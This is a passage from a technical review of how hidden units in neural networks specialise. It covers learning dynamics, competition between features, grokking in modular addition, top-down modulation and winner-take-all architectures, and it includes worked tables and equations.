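where s is the strength of the relation between the inputs and the target. If s is 1, a balanced pathway has a rate of 2, and one with an imbalance of 3 has a rate of about 3.6.

In the earlier example, two balanced two-layer pathways shared the target in proportion to their starting strengths. Imbalance changes how they share it. Suppose the target is 1, and unit A initially contributes 0.01 to the output while unit B contributes 0.0001. Different pairs of weights can produce these same contributions.

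| A's output and incoming weights | B's output and incoming weights | Imbalance of A and B | Final contributions of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0 and 0 | 0.99 and 0.01 |
| 1 and 0.01 | 0.01 and 0.01 | 1 and 0 | 0.9996 and 0.0004 |
| 1 and 0.01 | 1 and 0.0001 | 1 and 1 | 0.51 and 0.49 |

In the second row, A's large output weight makes its incoming weight grow quickly, and the residual is gone before B has grown much. In the third row, B also has a large output weight, so it almost catches up with A despite starting with a hundredth of A's contribution. The outcome depends on how the two units' imbalances compare.

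Jarvis and colleagues tested many combinations of the two imbalances and found a clear boundary between those where the faster pathway finishes learning before the slower one makes much progress and those where it doesn't. Raising the faster pathway's imbalance moves the network towards specialising, while raising the slower pathway's imbalance moves it away. The study considered only pathways whose output weights were larger than their incoming weights, because earlier work had found that the opposite imbalance discourages feature learning.

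They then turned to nonlinear networks with two student units and one teacher unit. They set the student's starting output weights to r cos θ and r sin θ, so r controls their overall size and θ their relative size. At θ = 0°, one weight is zero, and at 45° the two are equal. After training, they measured specialisation by entropy, which is low when one unit accounts for almost everything and highest when both account for the same amount. They calculated it for the units' incoming weights, their output weights and the product of the two, since a unit can contribute little because it barely responds or because its output weight is near zero.

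In both ReLU and sigmoidal networks, inequality between the starting output weights had the largest effect, but the overall scale of the weights also mattered. This is another case of top-down modulation through output weights.

Jarvis and colleagues found a similar effect in an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, trained on pictures of simple three-dimensional scenes. They multiplied the starting weights in the encoder's early layers by g and those in its last layer by 1/g. When g was 0.3, the units in the compressed code separated properties of the scene better than when it was 2, and the reconstructions were about equally good. The experiment is small, but it shows that this imbalance in starting weights can matter in a deeper network with realistic training.

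### What specialisation does to a second task

Two networks can perform equally well on one task and still react differently to the next. Jarvis and colleagues trained a student network on one teacher and then on a second, varying how similar the two teachers were. The student used the same incoming weights for both tasks but separate output weights for each.

Students that had specialised could forget the first task most when the two tasks were moderately similar. If the tasks are nearly identical, the unit that learned the first can be used for the second task with little change. If they are very different, the network uses its spare unit and leaves the first one alone. When the tasks are moderately similar, the network retrains the first unit and overwrites part of what it had learned.

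Students that had not specialised had no spare unit, so they reused all their units, and they forgot less the more similar the tasks were. A specialised student could show the same pattern if its output weights for the second task started out large and unequal, because those weights led it to reuse the unit already in use.

The same difference explains why the remedy for forgetting described earlier depends on specialisation. Elastic weight consolidation adds a penalty to the loss for the second task,

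(ξ/2) × sum of Fᵢ(Wᵢ − Wᵢ*)²

where Wᵢ* is a weight's value after the first task, Fᵢ estimates how much that weight mattered and ξ sets the strength of the penalty. In a specialised student, the spare unit's weights have a low F and stay free to learn. Penalty strengths of both 0.01 and 0.0001 gave low error on both tasks. Without specialisation, all the units have a similar F, so the penalty holds all of them in place, as it did at a strength of 1, or none, as at 0.000001.

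### A race inside each unit

The competition discussed so far has been between units or pathways. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes competition between features inside a single unit.

He et al. trained a network with 512 ReLU units to add two whole numbers from 0 to 22 and give the remainder after dividing by 23. Each unit has one incoming weight for each of the 23 numbers. At the start of training, these weights, plotted in order, form an irregular line that mixes waves at 11 frequencies. By the end, each unit's weights follow a single wave, and the 512 units together cover all 11 frequencies.

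To find out how a frequency wins, He and colleagues analysed units that square their input, starting from very small weights. For each frequency in a unit, let α be the size of the wave in the incoming weights and β its size in the output weights. Let D be the misalignment between them, which is zero when the phase of the output wave is twice that of the incoming one. Early in training,

dα/dt = 2p·α·β·cos D

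dβ/dt = p·α²·cos D

where p is 23. Both sizes grow fastest when D is zero, and D itself moves towards zero. A frequency with a misalignment of more than 90 degrees shrinks before it can grow.

Squaring makes the incoming weight count twice, so a frequency grows like the three-layer pathway described earlier, in which larger strengths grow by a larger percentage. If one of two perfectly aligned frequencies starts 10% larger, it is twice the size of the other by the time it has grown tenfold, and 11 times the size by the time it has grown a hundredfold.

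He et al. prove that if all the frequencies in a unit start at the same size, the one with the smallest misalignment wins. Their simulations show that a larger starting size also helps. The proof covers only the early stage, and weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights, can eliminate the losing frequencies later. When they trained a network on 75% of the possible sums with strong weight decay, the losing frequencies remained after the network had memorised its training examples. Weight decay then removed them, and the network began to generalise.

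Early in training, the network's output is close to zero, so each unit receives nearly the same error signal as it would if it were the only unit. The units therefore don't compete with one another, and neither do the frequencies within a unit. The frequencies grow independently at different speeds, and the fastest comes to dominate.

No mechanism distributes the frequencies among the units. The frequency that wins in each unit depends on that unit's random start, and with about 47 units for every frequency, the chance that no unit learns a given frequency is negligible. The network needs this variety because each unit's output contains errors as well as the correct answer. These errors mostly cancel when the network adds the outputs of many units with different phases, although weaker false peaks remain at twice each of the two input numbers.

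### Winning tickets

He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism, after a hypothesis that Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin published in 2019. Frankle and Carbin trained a network, removed the smallest weights, reset the rest to their starting values and trained again. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they found subnetworks less than 10–20% of the original size that reached about the same accuracy. The same subnetworks learned more slowly and reached lower accuracy when they started from new random weights. They called the successful subnetworks "winning tickets".

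Later work revised this. Another group found that the signs of the starting weights mattered more than their exact values. In larger networks, Frankle, Carbin and two colleagues had to reset the weights to their values from slightly later in training, between 0.1% and 7% of the way through. The original random draw therefore isn't enough to make a winning ticket in these networks, and the first part of training matters too. "Luck Matters" likewise found that the eventual winners stood out more clearly after the first pass through the data.

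The hypothesis concerns individual connections and whether a smaller network can be trained, not which feature a unit will learn. The result from He and colleagues is narrower, but it predicts the winning feature from the starting weights.

### Specialising without cluster labels

Abedsoltan and colleagues show that units can divide clusters among themselves in the same independent way. Their main experiment used 25 clusters and 4,096 hidden units. Each input has 60 numbers. The first 25 indicate its cluster, the next 25 include, for each cluster, one number that predicts the target there, and the last ten are irrelevant. The network has to discover both the clusters and which number matters in each.

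They compared four kinds of hidden unit. ReGLU and SwiGLU units have two sets of incoming weights. One set produces a value, and the other produces a gate that multiplies it. Many language models use SwiGLU. A ReGLU or SwiGLU unit counts as aligned only if both sets align with the same cluster. The table uses the alignment and exclusivity scores defined earlier, averaged over three training runs.

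| Kind of unit | Active units | Aligned with one cluster | Exclusive, among aligned units | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7% | 65.7% | 0.054 |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7% | 45.7% | 0.023 |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44.3% | 95.6% | 0.012 |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7% | 71.8% | 0.005 |

The "active" units are the smallest set that accounts for 99.9% of the total importance. An ordinary unit's importance is the size of its output weight times the length of its incoming weight vector. When Abedsoltan and colleagues gave the active units' weights random directions, almost none of the units were aligned, so these percentages are far above chance.

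More specialisation did not mean better predictions. GELU had the highest share of aligned units but more than four times the error of SwiGLU. ReLU had the lowest share, but so many of its units were active that it had the most units that were both aligned and exclusive, about 400, or 16 per cluster. Under Jarvis and colleagues' stricter definition, 16 units sharing a cluster would not count as specialisation.

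Their first theorem explains how the alignment begins. It assumes ReLU units without biases, tiny random incoming weights, output weights of zero, and a target that is the same cubic function of the predictive number in every cluster. As in modular addition, each unit at first learns independently of the others, adjusting its direction to correlate with the target.

That correlation is strongest when a unit concentrates on one cluster, because it depends on the cube of the unit's weight on each cluster's predictive number. Putting a weight of 1 on one cluster gives 1³ = 1, while splitting a weight vector of the same length equally between two gives 2 × 0.71³, or about 0.71. A mixture of clusters is unstable, so from almost every random start the unit moves towards a single cluster.

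Each unit's starting direction determines its cluster, and all clusters are equally likely. The theorem guarantees that m units cover all K clusters with a probability of more than

1 − K·e^(−m/K)

For 25 clusters, 196 units are enough for a 99% chance.

Under these assumptions, every unit aligns with a cluster early in training. In the experiment, only 15.7% of the active ReLU units were aligned at the end. The experiment used several target functions and units with biases, and training continued well into the later stage, when the units affect one another through the residual. Any of these differences could explain the gap, so the theorem is a better explanation of how specialisation can start than of how much of it remains after training.

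Abedsoltan and colleagues also asked whether specialisation helps. They compared their networks with the Recursive Feature Machine, a method that learns which directions in the input matter but uses the same directions for every input. The two performed about equally well with one or two clusters, but with more clusters the networks needed fewer examples. Given enough data, the networks also beat a method that received the true cluster labels but could not learn features.

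Their second theorem quantifies this advantage for perfectly separated clusters. A network can approach the correct function as K grows if the number of examples is proportional to K⁷. The Recursive Feature Machine fails when the number of examples is any fixed power of K, even if it already has the best single set of directions. However, the theorem assumes that the network is the best possible fit within a limit on the size of its weights. It therefore shows that specialised units make efficient learning possible, but doesn't show that gradient descent will find them.

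### When sharing wins the race

A race between pathways can also favour hidden units that serve several contexts over units that specialise in one. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, trained a ReLU network to list an item's properties in one of three contexts. Some properties were the same in every context, and others applied in only one.

The network had no such units. One group of hidden units was active in all three contexts, and three other groups were each active in two. Each of these three groups produced some properties that were wrong for the current context, and the other groups cancelled them. This is the mixed selectivity found in the prefrontal cortex, but with a regular structure.

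Learning speed explains which units learn which features. A pathway learns faster when its inputs and targets are more strongly related across the examples for which it is active. In this task, the group of units active in every context has the strongest relation, so it learns first. Groups active in two contexts then learn the remainder faster than groups active in one would. *Make Haste Slowly* proves that few other arrangements are possible with one hidden layer, and simulations of those show that the shared arrangement learns fastest. With four or five contexts, each context-dependent group was active in all but one. A second hidden layer made finer divisions possible, but the network still shared units across contexts.

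In a smaller experiment, the data determined which solution won. The network had to separate four points into two classes. It could use a straight boundary, based on a third coordinate that differed by 2Δ between the classes, or a separate set of units for each point. When Δ was above about 0.82, the straight boundary was faster to learn, and the network used it. Below that, the network learned a separate set of units for each point, even though a straight boundary would still have worked.

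Building separate modules into a network doesn't guarantee that they will specialise. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) studied linear modules, each a small network. The modules learned fully separate parts of a task only when the designer's division matched the structure of the data exactly.

### How much is rivalry?

Whether units specialise at all depends mostly on the data. In Abedsoltan and colleagues' task, each cluster has its own predictive number, so it helps for a unit to concentrate on one cluster. In the context task, the same items appear in every context and keep some of their properties, so a unit that serves several contexts learns faster. Both networks used ReLU units and small starting weights.

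Starting weights then determine which unit learns which feature. This is the best-supported of the three influences, because changing the starting weights changes the outcome, often in the way the theory predicts. In the two-unit networks, starting weights can also determine whether one unit learns a feature or both share it.

Competition matters most when there are few units per feature. If each of Saad and Solla's three student units had been matched to a teacher unit independently and at random, all three teacher units would have been covered only 22% of the time. The student units reliably avoid duplicates because they all learn from the same residual error. With hundreds of units for 11 frequencies or 25 clusters, independent random matching would cover every feature anyway.

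Competition can leave spare units with nothing to learn, as in the two-unit race. But in a wide network, different units learning different features is not evidence that they competed. The influences may also matter at different times. In Tian's 2025 three-stage theory of feature learning, units first learn independently and interact only later.

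## How do later layers steer units towards features that are still missing?

If each hidden unit learned independently, many would learn the same feature, and some features might be missed. Unless the layer is very wide, its units therefore have to influence one another, which they do through the backpropagated gradient.

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) works out how this gradient changes during grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but does well on new ones only much later. Tian divides training into three stages: the output layer first fits the examples using random hidden features, then each hidden unit learns a feature independently, and finally the units interact.

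### The gradient in each stage

Let F be a table of the hidden units' responses, with one row for each training example and one column for each unit. Y holds the targets and V the output weights. After subtracting the average from each column of F and Y, the gradient sent to the hidden layer is

G = (Y − FV)Vᵀ

This is the residual error times the output weights, as in the first worked example. The loss is squared error with weight decay of strength η.

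The output weights start small and random, so G is mostly noise at first. As they learn, a useful part of the gradient, YYᵀF, grows in proportion to training time. Once the output layer has found its best fit to the hidden responses, its weights are

V = BFᵀY, where B = (FᵀF + ηI)⁻¹

and I is the identity matrix. The gradient is then

G = P·YYᵀF·B, where P = η(FFᵀ + ηI)⁻¹

Here PY is the residual, and YᵀFB is the table of output weights with its rows and columns swapped.

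| Stage | Gradient sent to the hidden layer |
|---|---|
| 1. The output layer fits random features | Noise, plus a growing multiple of YYᵀF |
| 2. Units learn independently | Roughly proportional to η·YYᵀF |
| 3. Units interact | P·YYᵀF·B |

In a wide layer with random weights, different units' responses are almost uncorrelated, so P and B act much like ordinary numbers, which leaves the second-stage gradient. Each column of YYᵀF depends on only one unit's responses, so the units learn independently.

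Weight decay keeps this gradient from vanishing, because an output layer that fits every training example perfectly leaves no error for the hidden layer to learn from. If a single unit's responses match the target exactly, with both scaled to length 1, its output weight settles at 1/(1 + η), where η is the strength of the weight decay. This leaves a residual of η/(1 + η), so the signal to the unit is η/(1 + η)². That is 0.083 when η is 0.1, 0.0098 when η is 0.01, and zero without weight decay.

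### Each unit on its own

In the second stage, a unit with incoming weights w climbs an "energy" function,

E(w) = ½‖Yᵀσ(Xw)‖²

where X holds the inputs and σ is the activation function. The energy is high when the unit's responses differ between classes. Suppose the first two of four examples belong to one class and the last two to another. A unit with responses of 2, 2, 0 and 0 has an energy of 4, while one with responses of 2, 0, 2 and 0 has an energy of zero.

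Tian finds every peak of this function for modular addition with units that square their input. When the modulus M is odd, each peak is a wave of a single frequency. This is consistent with He and colleagues' finding that frequencies compete inside each unit. All the peaks have the same height, M/16, so nothing at this stage favours a frequency that other units have missed.

These peaks remain if the number of training examples is at least roughly proportional to M log M. With less data, the function can also have peaks at which a unit memorises particular examples, and these can be higher even though what the unit learns is less useful. For addition modulo 127, with 20% of the possible sums used for training, units learned single frequencies at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, but at 0.005 they memorised examples and reached a much higher energy.

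### Repulsion between similar units

As units learn, their responses become correlated, and B no longer acts like an ordinary number. The signal to unit 1 now depends on a mixture of all the units' responses,

b₁₁f₁ + b₁₂f₂ + b₁₃f₃ + …

where fⱼ holds unit j's responses and the b's are entries of B. In Theorem 6, Tian proves that b₁₂ is negative if units 1 and 2 respond similarly, after accounting for all the other units. Unit 2's responses then count against unit 1's.

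For two units with responses of length 1 and correlation c, and with η = 0.1, the diagonal entries are 1.1/(1.21 − c²) and the off-diagonal entries are −c/(1.21 − c²). The last two columns of the table give the units' output weights when the first unit's match to the target, f₁ᵀY, is 1 and the second's is 0.8.

| Correlation | Diagonal entry | Off-diagonal entry | Output weight of unit 1 | Output weight of unit 2 |
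|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.92 | −0.08 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 2.75 | −2.25 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

The output layer uses both units when they are nearly unrelated, but when they are nearly the same it relies almost entirely on the better one, and the other receives almost no gradient. With several outputs, the weaker unit can still receive a gradient from those where the differences between the units matter. At a correlation of 0.9, the mixture for unit 1 is 2.75f₁ − 2.25f₂, which amplifies what distinguishes the two units ten times as much as what they share. The factor YYᵀ then keeps only the part related to the targets, so the gradient doesn't push the units to differ in ways that don't help.

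Accounting for all the other units matters in a large layer. Suppose units 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.8 with a third unit. Then b₁₂ is +0.31, because the third unit accounts for more than all of the similarity between units 1 and 2.

### Removing features from the residual

Repulsion works through the output weights, while the other half of the gradient, the residual, directs units towards features the network lacks. Theorem 7 again covers tasks like modular addition with squaring units. Once the hidden layer has learned some frequencies and the output layer uses them correctly, the residual contains only the remaining frequencies, so the energy function has peaks only at those.

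For addition modulo 7, which has three frequencies, the heights of the peaks are:

| Frequencies already learned | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 1 | No peak | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 1 and 2 | No peak | No peak | 0.44 |

Tian calls this top-down modulation. In "Luck Matters", the term meant the effect of the weights above a unit, whereas here the change comes from what the network has already learned to output.

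The theorem treats each frequency as either fully learned or missing, and doesn't describe how quickly units respond. By the same formula, a unit that carries only frequency 1 gets no gradient once the network has learned frequency 1, so the gradient won't move it to frequency 2. Redirection should therefore mostly affect units that haven't settled on a frequency yet.

### An optimizer that adds diversity

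Theorem 8 concerns Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024. When many units are learning the same feature, that feature can dominate the layer's gradient. Muon rescales the gradient to the same strength in every independent direction, so strengths of 3 in one direction and 0.1 in another both become 1.

Tian analyses a simplified model in which the feature with the largest initial advantage always wins a unit. If the features are equally likely and the units independent, covering L features takes an average of L(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/L) units. That is about 145 units for the 35 frequencies in addition modulo 71. With Muon, the pull of features that other units have already learned falls by at least half compared with the pull of new ones. The average is then at most

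2⁻ᵃ × 145 + (1 − 2⁻ᵃ) × 35

where a is larger when the starting values are more alike. With a = 2, this comes to about 63 units.

The proof assumes that each unit finishes learning before the next begins, but in practice they all learn at once. Still, Tian found that Muon reached a lower test loss than Adam, a standard optimizer, on addition modulo 71 when the hidden layer was small. This result fits the theory but doesn't show which frequencies the units learned. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) gives more direct evidence that the choice of learning rule matters, because one variant produced a network that relied on more frequencies than a reference network did.

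### What the experiments support

Tian's main experiment used addition modulo 71, with 2,048 hidden units and 2,016 of the 5,041 possible sums for training. The network grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002, but without weight decay it fitted the training sums and never generalised. The output weights changed first and the hidden weights later, as the theory predicts.

These results support the first two stages better than the third. FᵀF stayed diagonal to within about 8% throughout training, so most pairs of units were too dissimilar to repel each other much. There were also about 58 units for each frequency, enough for independent random starts to cover all 35 frequencies on their own.

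The formulas for the later stages assume the output layer is always at its best fit. Tian tested this assumption by calculating the best output weights exactly after every step instead of training them. The networks still grokked, more slowly for a modulus of 23 but faster for 41, 89 and 127.

Weight decay is sufficient for grokking in this theory but not necessary. Other researchers have seen grokking without it when they used a large initial learning rate, small starting weights or a modified softmax that delays a perfect fit. Tian attributes this to the hidden layer getting enough useful gradient before the residual disappears. Starting the output weights at zero, which removes the initial noise, also sped up feature learning, by up to about ten times in deeper networks. Weight decay sustains the gradient to the hidden weights but also shrinks those weights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics*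 (2026) examines what determines whether a unit develops a dominant frequency or weight decay suppresses it.

### An independent test

Xu (2026), in *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in*, repeated the main experiment and found the same contrast between training with and without weight decay. Xu also varied the strength of the weight decay. According to Tian's theory, halving it should roughly double the time the network takes to generalise.

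| Weight decay | Passes through the data before test accuracy reached 50% |
|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 102 |
| 0.0002 | 101 |
| 0.0001 | 174 |
| 0.00005 | 312 |
| 0.00001 (one run) | 1,094 |

Weaker decay did delay generalisation, though by somewhat less than predicted, and the two strongest settings gave almost the same result.

To test repulsion, Xu replayed the training runs and, at five points, rebuilt B from the units' responses. Each time, Xu checked whether the 200 most similar pairs of units had entries in B with the opposite sign to their remaining similarity, as Theorem 6 requires. The table gives medians over five runs with squaring units.

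| Passes through the data | Similarity of the pairs | Agreement with the sign rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 86.5% |
| 100 | 0.22 | 89.5% |
| 175 | 0.40 | 95.5% |
| 250 | 0.59 | 97.0% |
| 300 | 0.64 | 98.5% |

In one run with ReLU units, agreement rose from 91% to 100%. Xu concludes that repulsion becomes observable during training and that the theorem holds across activation functions.

The sign rule can't support the first conclusion, and the second needs no experiment, because the rule is true of any set of responses. Xu approximated the remaining similarity using the matrix P defined above, and a few lines of algebra give

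FᵀPF = ηI − η²B

Each off-diagonal entry on the left is −η² times the matching entry of B, so the two have opposite signs unless both are zero. Agreement should be 100% even for random responses, before any training. The misses must come from errors in the computation, which can easily flip a sign when η² is only 0.00000004.

The most similar pairs of units grew more alike during training, and with ReLU units their similarity reached 1.00. If there was repulsion, it did not keep these units apart. This doesn't contradict Theorem 6, which gives the sign of one part of the gradient, not the direction in which the units end up moving. Xu also selected new pairs at each point in training, and some duplication is unavoidable with 58 units per frequency.

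Xu then looked for a sign of repulsion in the weight changes. With squaring units, recent changes collapsed onto two main directions in all 15 runs with weight decay, after about 174 passes, and in none of the 15 runs without it. But the networks had typically reached 99% test accuracy about 35 passes before the collapse, so it can't explain how they generalised. Networks with ReLU units generalised without the collapse. Xu did not test Theorem 7 or Theorem 8.

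### One feature at a time

Redirection is easier to see in networks that start with tiny weights. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, describe training in such networks as two alternating steps. At first, every hidden unit is dormant, meaning that it contributes almost nothing to the output. Unlike a dead unit, it still learns. It turns towards the direction with the greatest utility, which is

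the average over all inputs of the unit's contribution × the residual

Dormant units barely change the residual, so they don't affect one another. Eventually one grows large enough to become active. The active units then reduce the loss together until they can't improve further, and the new residual gives the dormant units a new utility to maximise. The loss falls in steps as this process repeats.

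Kunin and colleagues applied this to modular addition, with the numbers encoded so that some frequencies are stronger than others. They prove that dormant squaring units turn towards the strongest frequency. Once the active units have learned that frequency, it drops out of the utility, which otherwise keeps the same form. This is the same kind of redirection as in Theorem 7, but here the strength of each frequency also determines the order in which the units learn them.

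In one experiment, 18 hidden units learned addition modulo 20 with three frequencies of strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The loss at each step is the sum of the squared strengths of the frequencies still missing, divided by 20. The estimated minimum wait for the next frequency is inversely proportional to the cube of its strength, if the dormant units start from the same size each time.

| Strengths learned so far | Loss | Next strength | Relative minimum wait |
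|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.56 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.56 | 5 | 8 |
| 10 and 5 | 0.31 | 2.5 | 64 |
| All three | 0 | – | – |

In practice, dormant units keep growing while they wait, so the later waits can be shorter than this. The network learned the frequencies in the predicted order. Six units are enough to represent one frequency fully, so a group of units, rather than a single winner, learns each feature. In the usual encoding, which Tian used, all frequencies are equally strong, so this theory gives no reason for the network to learn one before the others.

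Kunin and colleagues prove that their two-step description matches gradient descent only for a simple kind of linear network, as the starting weights approach zero. For modular addition, they also assume that a whole group of units becomes active at once. They acknowledge that loss curves in practice don't always show visible steps.

### Local patterns that matter globally

Later layers can also favour some features before the network has learned any. Tian (2022), in *Understanding the Role of Nonlinearity in Training Dynamics of Contrastive Learning*, shows this for contrastive learning, a method that needs no labels. The network receives two versions of each example and learns to give them similar outputs, while giving different examples different outputs.

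With a single layer of linear units, every unit learns the strongest pattern in the data. Tian calls this "a winner-take-all effect", where the winner is the pattern that all the units learn. ReLU units can learn different patterns, depending on their starting weights.

Tian then adds a second layer above units that each receive a separate part of the input. When the inputs come in two overall types, the gradient fed back from the upper layer adds a pull towards the local pattern that best distinguishes the types. Tian calls this global modulation and proves that it makes a unit with random starting weights more likely to learn that pattern.

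For example, suppose a unit's weights on two patterns are 0.6 and 0.8, and each grows at a percentage rate equal to its own size. The second pattern wins. If global modulation raises the first pattern's rate by 0.3, to 0.9, the first pattern wins instead. If starting directions were spread evenly between the two patterns, the first would win 64% of the time instead of 50%.

The proof covers the case where each part of the input has one unit and the upper layer learns much faster than the lower one. Tian also ran a simulation with more units, using sequences of ten tokens generated from 40 templates. Each template fixed the tokens at five positions and left the others random. The ReLU units learned the tokens the templates used and ignored the random ones.

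Global modulation predicts this result, but so do simpler explanations. When the templates used three tokens at a position, each of the three appeared there in about 19% of sequences, while each other token appeared there in 2.5%. The random tokens also changed between the two versions of an example, so the training task rewarded the network for ignoring them.

### Beyond two layers

The main theorems on repulsion, redirection and global modulation cover networks with at most two layers of weights. Tian's 2025 results on which features emerge also depend on the algebraic structure of tasks like modular addition. Both that theory and the one by Kunin and colleagues use squared error rather than cross-entropy. Tian doesn't predict how long the network takes to move from one stage to the next. The first-stage analysis assumes that no unit's responses are a combination of the others'. This can't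 hold in the main experiment, which has more hidden units than training examples.

In Tian's sketch for deeper networks, the lowest layer should learn first, because the layers above it receive only random features until it does. Connections that skip layers should help by carrying a cleaner gradient down to it. In ReLU networks with two, three and four layers trained on modular addition, the lowest layer did learn distorted versions of single-frequency waves, although deeper networks took longer to train. Tian expects later layers to redirect the layers just below them in the third stage too, but leaves the detailed analysis to future work.

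## What happens when competition is built into a deep network?

Engineers can make hidden units compete by letting only the strongest respond to each input, then train the whole network with backpropagation. A silenced unit has no effect on the output, so it receives no gradient from the task.

An early lead can therefore grow. Suppose two units compete, both with an output weight of 1, and the input is (2, 1). Unit P has weights (0.5, 0.2) and responds with 1.2. Unit Q has weights (0.4, 0.3) and would respond with 1.1, but P silences it. If the target is 2, the error is 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.1, one update to the incoming weights raises P's response to 1.6, while Q's stays at 1.1. P's lead grows from 0.1 to 0.5, so P is more likely to win on similar inputs too.

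If the target is 0.5 instead, the same kind of update lowers P's response to 0.85, and Q wins next time. A chance early win makes later wins more likely only when training strengthens the winner. This feedback is a bigger problem when whole groups of units compete, because a group that receives more examples gets better at the task, and training then sends it even more examples.

### Small blocks of competing units

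*Compete to Compute* (Srivastava, Masci and colleagues, 2013) divided each hidden layer into pairs of linear units. The unit with the larger weighted sum passes it on unchanged, and the other outputs zero. This "local winner-take-all" rule was the only nonlinearity in the hidden layers. Exactly one unit in each pair wins, even if both sums are negative, whereas two ReLU units can both be on or both be off. Like Q above, a losing unit can recover when training weakens the other unit in its pair.

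A network of such pairs misclassified 1.28% of MNIST test images without using the layout of the pixels. The best comparable ReLU network at the time misclassified 1.43%, or 1.30% with dropout, which silences random hidden units during training.

The pairs also reduced forgetting. Srivastava and colleagues trained networks on the digits 0 to 4 and then on 5 to 9. Afterwards, they restored the output layer from the first task, so any new errors on the first five digits came from changes in the hidden layers.

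| Test error on digits 0 to 4 | Competing pairs | ReLU | Sigmoidal units |
|---|---|---|---|
| After learning 0 to 4 | 1.6% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| After then learning 5 to 9 | 6.1% | 16.6% | 57.8% |

These are averages over ten random starts, and the results varied a lot between starts. With other learning rates, the advantage over ReLU was usually about a factor of two.

Maxout, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2013, passes on only the largest value in each block of units, and all the units in a block share the same output weights. In a local winner-take-all block, each unit has its own output weights, so the backpropagated gradient depends on which unit wins. Top-down modulation through these weights can therefore pull competing units towards different features, which it cannot do in a maxout block.

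In *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks*, Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2014) asked how much information the pattern of winners carries. For each image, they recorded only which units in the last hidden layer were active, as a string of ones and zeros. They then classified test images by finding the training images with the most similar strings.

| Network and test set | Error of the network | Error using only the pattern of active units |
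|---|---|---|
| Competing pairs, MNIST | 1.42% | 1.54% |
| Maxout, MNIST | 1.16% | 1.31% |
| ReLU, MNIST | 1.61% | 1.58% |
| Maxout, CIFAR-10 | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| Maxout, CIFAR-100 | 34.5% | 43.6% |

On the easier tasks, the pattern of active units is enough to identify the class almost as well as the full network does. This pattern also forms early in training. In one run, the average unit switched on or off for up to 20% of the images between early passes through the data, but for less than 5% after about three passes.

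However, the ReLU network's pattern was just as informative, and its units don't suppress one another. Each unit only has a fixed threshold of zero, which Srivastava and colleagues count as a form of competition. The informative patterns are therefore not evidence that units need to compete with one another to specialise.

*Nonparametric Bayesian Deep Networks with Local Competition* (2018) describes a method that removes unneeded parts of a network as it trains. In a small image classifier whose units competed in pairs, the method kept 6 feature maps in each of two layers. With ReLU units, it kept 10 in one layer and 16 in the other, and the error was the same.

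### Groups of units that compete for images

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, made larger groups of units compete. They divided a hidden layer into K groups, called modules, and defined a module's "energy" as the length of the vector of its units' responses. For each image, the module with the most energy stays on, and a mask sets the others to zero.

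To prevent one module from winning everything, they add a routing loss that doesn't use class labels. A softmax first turns the modules' energies into probabilities. Entropy measures how evenly probabilities are spread, and the routing loss is

average entropy for each image − entropy of the average probabilities

The first term is small when each choice is clear (sharpness). The second lowers the loss when the modules share the images evenly (balance). For two modules and two images, the loss works out as follows:

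| Probabilities for image 1 | Probabilities for image 2 | Sharpness term | Balance term | Routing loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.33 | −0.69 | −0.37 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |

Only clear and different choices lower the routing loss. This loss uses the energies from before the mask, so losing modules still receive a gradient from it, but none from the classification task.

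The main test used ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and a small convolutional network with four modules in the second of its three fully connected hidden layers. Rossigneux and Haroun compared this network with an ordinary one and with a "clustered" one, trained to keep its strongest weights inside predefined groups. Mutual information, which measures how much the choice of module reveals about the class, can't exceed 1.39 when the four modules are used equally.

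| Network | Test accuracy | Mutual information between module and class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.04 |
| Clustered weights | 57.7% | 0.05 |
| Competing modules | 57.8% | 0.65 |

Competition lowered accuracy by about one percentage point and made the modules much more specific. Related classes, such as different breeds of dog, shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance. With 8 or 16 modules, the groups of classes became finer, and accuracy with 16 was still 56.8%. Accuracy fell to 51.0% in a network with a learned router, a separate set of weights that chooses the module.

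Competition between modules lowered accuracy in the first fully connected layer, but slightly raised it in single training runs when used in the third layer, or in the second and third together. Early features are probably useful for many classes, so limiting each image to one module discards some of them.

In a control experiment, Rossigneux and Haroun kept the routing loss but left every module on during training. The modules' energies still came to depend on the class, so specialisation didn't require withholding the task gradient from the losing modules. But the network performed poorly when only the strongest module stayed on at test time, because its modules, trained without the mask, had learned to rely on one another.

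Removing modules gives weaker evidence of specialisation. In the second layer, removing a module lowered accuracy by 22.4 percentage points on the classes that mainly used it and by 11.4 on the others, a gap of 11.0. The same test on arbitrary blocks of units in the ordinary network gave a gap of 10.6. In the third layer the difference was clearer, with a gap of 18.2 compared with 6.8 in the ordinary network. A module can therefore carry much more information about a class without being much more necessary for recognising that class in particular.

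### Routing in language models

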